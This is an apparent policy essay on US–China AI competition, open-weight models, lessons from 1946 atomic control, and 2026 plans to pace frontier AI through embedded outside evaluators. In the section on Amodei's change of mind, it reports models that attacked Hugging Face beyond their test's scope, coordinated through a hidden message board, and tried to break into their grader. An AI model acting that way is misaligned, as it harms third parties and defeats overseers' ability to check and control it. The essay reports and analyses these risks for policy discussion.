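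Such limits would do little if only some countries adopted them. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one company's model controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Anthropic has a different reason for not focusing on open weights. It worries mainly that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for repression or military dominance, and it argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. On that view, a country could stop publishing weights and become more threatening.

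The House committees examined how American companies use Chinese models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They compared this use to American carriers buying cheap Huawei network equipment until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. But they also found that the United States has no open model competitive on price and performance, and their recommendations begin under the heading "Build the American Alternative". If Congress follows that advice, Chinese openness will have led the United States to compete harder.

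### Beijing hasn't decided

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Many observers took this as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they read too much into one line. Xi went on to call for stronger awareness of risk and better measures against loss of control. The open-source phrase also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed.

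Webster writes that the Chinese government wants both development and security and hasn't settled how to balance them. Open release wins China attention, goodwill and customers for its cloud services, and it puts pressure on expensive American products. Shortages of advanced chips also make it hard for Chinese companies to serve many users while training new models, and publishing the weights lets others run the models on their own hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could.

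Some officials were considering limits before the speech. Nine days earlier, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Reuters revealed that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to forbid public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The most capable models are among the targets, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

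The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid services. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for exporting open-source technology. That leaves some doubt about the first release of a new top model, which isn't public beforehand. CNAS's "A Closing Door on Open Weights?" calls the draft a potential shift in China's long embrace of open models. In November, Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Communist Party's main newspaper praised open models as a way to make AI more inclusive.

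### A shared good or a weapon

On a favourable reading, open weights lower the stakes of the race. A hospital in a poor country can run a strong model on its own machines, small companies can build on it, and no government or company can take the model back. Losing the race is less frightening if the loser still gets most of the benefits a few months later. This can be true even if Beijing's motives are selfish, because the models work equally well for people who want nothing to do with China.

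In the hostile reading, a country that is behind uses openness to reduce the leaders' income and gain influence. The House committees point to state investment and subsidised computing, which help Chinese developers charge prices that American companies struggle to match. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a plan to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Rivals can't count on the sharing to last, as with OpenAI's early openness.

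Most of what has happened so far fits both readings. The most informative test would come if a Chinese developer took a clear lead. If it kept publishing its best models, it would be giving up a real advantage, which neither OpenAI nor Meta has been willing to do. If it withheld only models with dangerous abilities, as Z.ai briefly did, that would be compatible with a genuine wish to share, but withholding whichever models rank highest would look like competition.

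Licences provide earlier evidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. But the House committees report that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If such terms become more common as customers come to depend on the models, the hostile reading becomes more convincing.

The effect of open models on the race should show up in how long the leading companies spend on safety tests after a strong open release. They should be willing to test for longer if open access makes coming second less damaging, and should test for less time if it makes them hurry. Anyone could check this if companies published when they finished training each model, how long they tested it and which tests they cut short.

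## Inspection between rival states: the 1946 atomic plan and the 2026 US–China dialogue

Rival governments that doubt each other's honesty have little reason to trust published test results, so they have often asked for inspections. In 1946 the United States proposed to put the world's atomic industry under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Eighty years later, the United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of incidents, but they haven't agreed to any inspections.

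### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who joined the Allied bomb project in 1943, worried about an arms race before anyone had built a bomb. In July 1944 he warned President Roosevelt that the Western lead would be temporary. He wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before the weapon was ready, because he thought a later approach couldn't build the same confidence.

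Bohr thought disclosure alone would not prevent a secret competition. States would also have to be open about their industry and military preparations, and he admitted that they were unlikely to agree to this without a guarantee of common security in return. In an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, he argued for "an open world" in which people and information could cross borders freely.

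Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the approach in September 1944 and agreed to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking secrets to the Russians. But Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, and Stalin knew a good deal about it by the time President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him in July 1945. Their reports didn't reassure him. Bohr hoped a voluntary disclosure would be different because it would also reveal something about Western intentions, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have seen it that way.

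### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied much of the technical thinking.

The consultants considered a ban on atomic weapons that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods" and decided it wouldn't provide security. Countries need uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors for atomic power as well as for bombs. If national governments ran them, inspectors would have to judge whether a legal plant had an illegal purpose, and each government would suspect the others of preparing to divert material.

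The 1946 plan proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium and run every dangerous activity itself. Countries could continue safe activities, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be in violation, and inspectors wouldn't need to prove a motive. Pacing AI lacks such a clear line between permitted and prohibited activities.

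The Authority would also do research, because inspectors who fell behind technically would miss new ways to cheat. It would spread its plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

The transition was harder to design. The United States would hand over knowledge and plants in stages, and the report left open when the country would stop making bombs.

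### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch offered the UN Atomic Energy Commission a tougher version, with swift punishment for violators. He insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. He also loosened the requirement that the Authority own the mines. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

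Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a ban and destroy their bombs within three months, and each government would punish violations under its own laws. He also rejected any change to the veto. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

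### Inspection, order, veto and mistrust

Inspection was a serious obstacle, but the Soviet position on it changed. Gromyko's first proposal included no international inspection. In June 1947 the Soviet government accepted regular inspections of declared plants and special investigations of suspected violations. It still refused international ownership, and Western governments thought its offer would make it too easy to hide plants.

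The order of steps was harder to resolve, because each side's plan left the other exposed during the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its programme while the United States kept its bombs, of which it had about nine in mid-1946. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them.

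The veto mattered less than its prominence in the debate suggests, and dropping Baruch's demand would probably not have saved the plan. Acheson thought Baruch's emphasis on punishment was a mistake, because nobody could punish a great power without a war, whatever the UN's voting rules. The Soviet government had reason to object to the demand, since the United States could usually count on a UN majority. But it also rejected the international authority and the staged transfer, both of which came from the original report.

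Mistrust made each of these problems harder to solve. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice. If Holloway is right, better drafting could not have produced an agreement in 1946, though approaching Stalin earlier might still have made the rivalry less bitter.

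Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons for AI from this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans for international control of a dangerous technology can win wide support, but that some of it may be shallow or cynical. A government can back a plan because it expects the other side to refuse and take the blame. They also warned that secrecy can do harm, as when it kept Bohr's proposal out of public debate until the bomb existed.

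### What an inspector takes home

Inspections that show a country is complying with an agreement can also reveal its secrets. A survey of Soviet uranium would have shown whether anyone was mining illegally, but it would also have given American military planners a better map of a closed country. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main reason arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they endanger the country they are inspecting. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions, and states then prefer an arms race.

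For AI, the danger depends on what inspectors look at:

- Counting chips in a data centre reveals its size and layout, which would help an attacker.
- Testing a model reveals how capable it is and where its weaknesses are.
- Reading the training code reveals methods that a rival could copy.
- Access to the weights creates a chance to steal the whole model.

Even the first of these checks amounts to capability transparency, which can make a race worse if the two sides learn that they are nearly level.

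The trade-off also affects talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say little.

*The Manhattan Trap* uses work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain when the trade-off is manageable. Arms control is most likely to succeed when the military version of a technology is easy to tell apart from the civilian one and the technology isn't integrated into the rest of society. By that standard, controlling AI in general is close to hopeless. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence is different, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. They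 suggest keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit them without seeing the military systems.

This is the most doubtful step in their case for verification. Frontier developers sell general-purpose models to millions of customers, and a company could reach superintelligence through a series of such products without starting a separate project. Inspectors would then be looking at the same computers and methods that the company uses for its commercial products. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or train models with far less computing power.

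### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman, who wrote the paper in December 2024 and published it the following month, call the choice between racing and restraint a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They take their assumptions from people who favour a race and ask what follows from them:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which means that it would arrive as a sudden leap and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
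2. States act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. States understand what superintelligence could do.

Being first would matter less if AI progress were gradual, because rivals could keep up or interfere. If progress is sudden, the winner has little time to learn how to control the AI system. Whoever controls it would also have overwhelming power at home, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

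Secrecy doesn't protect a state that is ahead. If spies get into its project, rivals can copy the work and erase the lead, and if they can't get in, a rival that fears defeat may attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer joint restraint.

They illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they say verification "could be far from perfect" and still work.

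But an example in the same paper requires much more confidence. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build. If the risks of war and a domestic seizure of power raised the danger of building from 10 to 30 percent, 70 percent confidence would be enough.

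How reliable verification must be therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is. A government that thinks the danger is small will demand near-certainty that its rival is complying, which no inspection system is likely to provide. Evidence about the risks of AI could help secure an agreement as much as better inspection could.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) reach a similar conclusion about racing without relying so heavily on one sudden leap. They point out that the United States might lose the race, that racing could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the winning AI.

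In their account of how a war might start, AI "escapes easy counting", whereas a government can count planes and missiles. Two governments might look at the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger, and both enter a confrontation expecting to win. A cyberattack could make this worse by disabling one side's systems without its knowledge. Fear of falling behind might also lead a weaker state to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

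Rendall and his co-authors cite some dissenting views. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But in a crisis, a state could act on its fear of an imminent first strike even if that fear is mistaken. The problem of counting also weakens Katzke and Futerman's optimism, since a satellite can find a data centre without showing how capable the model inside it is. However, Rendall and his co-authors note that advanced AI might help monitor agreements.

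### The case for a democratic lead

Supporters of an American lead think restraint is more dangerous than it looks. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it. If he is right, these supporters would rather a group of democracies had superintelligence than an authoritarian government did. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called on democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI.

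The best version of this argument is also about safety, since Bostrom pointed out that a big lead gives a developer time for precautions. Supporters of a lead can add that inspection would be lopsided, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers would help expose an American violation, while a Chinese one could stay hidden for years. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

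These are good reasons to distrust an agreement without strong checks, but weaker reasons to prefer a race. A lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety and the rival tolerates being behind. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would accept an American project without attacking it only if China thought it could still win. That requires a close race, which leaves no time for caution. The present lead of a few months is also shorter than many safety programmes would need.

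Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China could discuss AI safety because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The country in the lead has more to offer in a negotiation, but Baruch also negotiated from a lead, and the Soviet government saw his plan as an attempt to make that lead permanent.

### The September 2026 summit

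American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, with poor results. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The two governments then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years. Aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reported that they agreed to resume talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

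On 20 September, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described an exchange at that month's trade talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

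According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the visit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is misleading. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese statement the next day called the talks the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts. The American one promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese one "in November".

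Trump made it clear that he hadn't agreed to slow down. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

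The published AI commitments neither limit development nor provide for inspection. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also don't settle what counts as an incident or what each side must tell the other. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

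Chinese commentators see the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, proposed an agenda for November. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that doesn't. Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that there had been too little time in September for such details.

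### Has the dialogue met since?

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese account of that meeting does not mention a session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government is known to have published a definition of an incident or a schedule for reporting one.

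Bessent announced one result from Shenzhen. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't conduct major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account records only Xi's general remark about human control. A rival also can't see from outside whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

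The two countries kept competing before and after the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. After returning, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

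### 1946 and 2026 compared

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors would check | Mines, enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres, training runs, unreleased models and safety tests |
| Hard to hide | Large plants | The largest data centres |
| Easier to hide | Bombs and material already made | Copied weights, better methods and the purpose of a training run |
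| Civilian use | Mostly a hope | Already widespread |
| Who is ahead | The United States, with the only bombs | The United States, by months |
| What the leader offered | International control, then disarmament | Talks and a channel for warnings |

For both atomic weapons and AI, production is easier to inspect than what a country has already produced. But anyone who copies a model's weights can make as many more copies as they like, which a thief can't do with a stolen bomb. AI also lacks an equivalent of uranium, a scarce material that every bomb program needs. Advanced chips come closest, and a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence relies on tracking them. Checking how carefully a company works is harder still and might require evaluators inside it.

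The smaller American lead could make an agreement easier, because a freeze today would leave both countries with similar models, whereas a freeze in 1946 would have left only the United States with the bomb. But a close race also gives each side more reason to cheat, since a few months of secret work could change who is ahead. Chip controls could also make an agreement harder. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably "many years behind", so Beijing may see a limit that leaves American chip controls in place as a way of keeping China behind.

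The incident channel avoids most of the transparency–security trade-off because each government decides what to report, but this also means it can't prove that either is showing restraint. A warning might even speed up the race, as in Ding's model, and here it would go to the rival government.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, which is a closer precedent for the channel than the Baruch Plan. Eight months later they signed their first limits on long-range missiles, which each side could check with its own satellites. They didn't accept regular on-site inspections of missile forces until a 1987 treaty. The dialogue could also move from warnings to limits, but an AI agreement might need inspectors much sooner, because satellites can't show what a data centre is training.

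## From the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 plan to slow down under outside inspection

In 2023 an open letter asked the whole AI industry to pause for six months, but no company agreed. In October 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, as the first step in a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Companies can accept this kind of inspection without waiting for their governments to agree on it.

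### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and binding on every major developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed early, and tens of thousands of people eventually added their names.

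Some critics thought the request was unworkable. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said that only governments could enforce a pause, and that stopping a technology they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

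Others preferred transparency to a halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that the letter focused on imagined future AI and neglected harm that companies were already causing. They wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs, which OpenAI had just declined to do for GPT-4. Such disclosure would help people find out whether a company had trained a model on their work. It would do less to calm a race, because it would show rivals how to build a model but not how carefully its developer had tested it.

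The developers carried on. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not announcing a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within the six months, but that was probably because OpenAI's rivals were still catching up.

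### What had changed by 2026

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world, or deceive or hack to any significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

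This is a good argument about technical research, but it leaves out the other work the letter proposed for the six months. Developers could have agreed on safety protocols and rules for outside auditors regardless of what GPT-4 could do. More than three years later, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside an AI company should see or how they should report it.

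Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He fears that if this process, known as recursive self-improvement, continues unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

The second was an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage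 was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### The July statement

Before Amodei wrote his essay, employees of the leading companies had asked for a way to slow down. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, though other counts are slightly higher. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but said that the world might need more time and currently has no way to get it.

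AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines the phrase more exactly as controlling when developers within a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be best, though its earlier plan put international coordination first.

The signatories warn about competitive pressure, but they don't claim that nobody can slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the problem as one of willingness, commenting that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who have considerable influence over how fast their own companies move.

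Some of them expect companies to act first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a comment quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). He believes no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

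### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offers a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
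3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Only the first step is binding, and only on Anthropic, which committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. No law requires Anthropic to keep them, and Amodei's call for governments to require them at other companies is not binding. The second step needs agreement across the industry. The third has gone no further than the dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China.

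Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, but it doesn't slow development by itself. Its value depends on what companies promise. Evaluators at Anthropic might confirm that the company waited for its safety work to catch up before training a stronger model, but only if the company had said what it was waiting for.

### Evaluators inside the company

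Outside evaluators usually get access to a model only briefly, when it is nearly finished. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

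Embedded evaluators see much more of the process. They can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the people responsible. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for problems it has missed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work on these terms. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess.

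The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive information.

METR published the results of the first round on 5 November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

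In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also said publicly, as Anthropic had not, that it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had also read the private version of the risk report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement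 was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private report, and only a reader with access to both could have known that.

METR's finding also answers some of the doubts about Amodei's first concern. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes one professor who dismissed talk of recursive self-improvement as a "hype train". Another critic, Giansiracusa, objected that AI writing more of a company's code shows only that the technology is helpful. That objection was reasonable when code was the main evidence. But outsiders have now seen internal data that suggest research really has sped up, though a doubling doesn't prove that the process will run out of control.

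Embedded evaluators can't settle every dispute about safety. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Six people also can't follow everything a large company does, and a team at Anthropic can't tell whether another company is running a secret project. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

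The arrangement is still an interesting attempt to provide safety transparency without much capability transparency. Evaluators see confidential information and publish a judgement, so a rival can learn that Anthropic is being careful without learning its methods. But the rival has to trust METR's judgement. Safety and capability information also aren't fully separated, since news that a company's research has sped up tends to make its competitors hurry.

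### How this goes beyond disclosure laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish information about safety. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI law.

| Measure | Who it covers | What outsiders get |
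|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and reports of serious incidents to the state within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar information about safety, with reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code | Companies that sign it | Detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, usually with some outside evaluation |
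| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise | Evaluators see internal evidence, and the public gets their conclusions with redactions |

Under SB 53, a developer has to say how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to use any. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would require regular reports on a developer's overall risks and at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amodei had already concluded in June, in an essay with the same title, that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough.

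A company can disclose only what it knows. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI didn't know about its models' shared message board until the models had attacked someone. Embedded evaluators might have found the board sooner because they can examine how a company trains its models, though OpenAI's own staff had the same access and missed it.

The new laws gave the 2023 critics who preferred transparency to a pause part of what they wanted, but the laws cover safety more than training data and model design. The company that supported them most loudly now says it also needs inspectors and a slower pace.

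### What companies have done since September

Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. On 18 September, less than a week after it appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would help evaluate its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

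The other leading American companies made a looser promise. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and put a committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems found.

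The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An outside auditor under the accord may have much less access than METR has at Anthropic, because the companies promised an independent check but didn't promise to let auditors work in their offices.

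In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and a slower overall pace. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken its first voluntary steps in this direction and hoped to formalise them over time.

He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely. Anthropic itself would make that judgement, though evaluators who can publish their disagreement would make bad news harder to ignore.

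### Should the leader set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the company winning the race should write its rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits it. The company can also revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

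Amodei's essay gives this objection some support. He says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits whoever is ahead. But a plan that helps Anthropic may also reduce risk. The leading developers have the most freedom to be careful, and they are unlikely to agree to a slowdown that would end their lead.

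Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because governments make them. Karpf also sees a problem with pay, since he says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less than the employees beside them for similar work may apply for those jobs. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He thinks the most likely result resembles Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent, with no powers that Anthropic can't take away.

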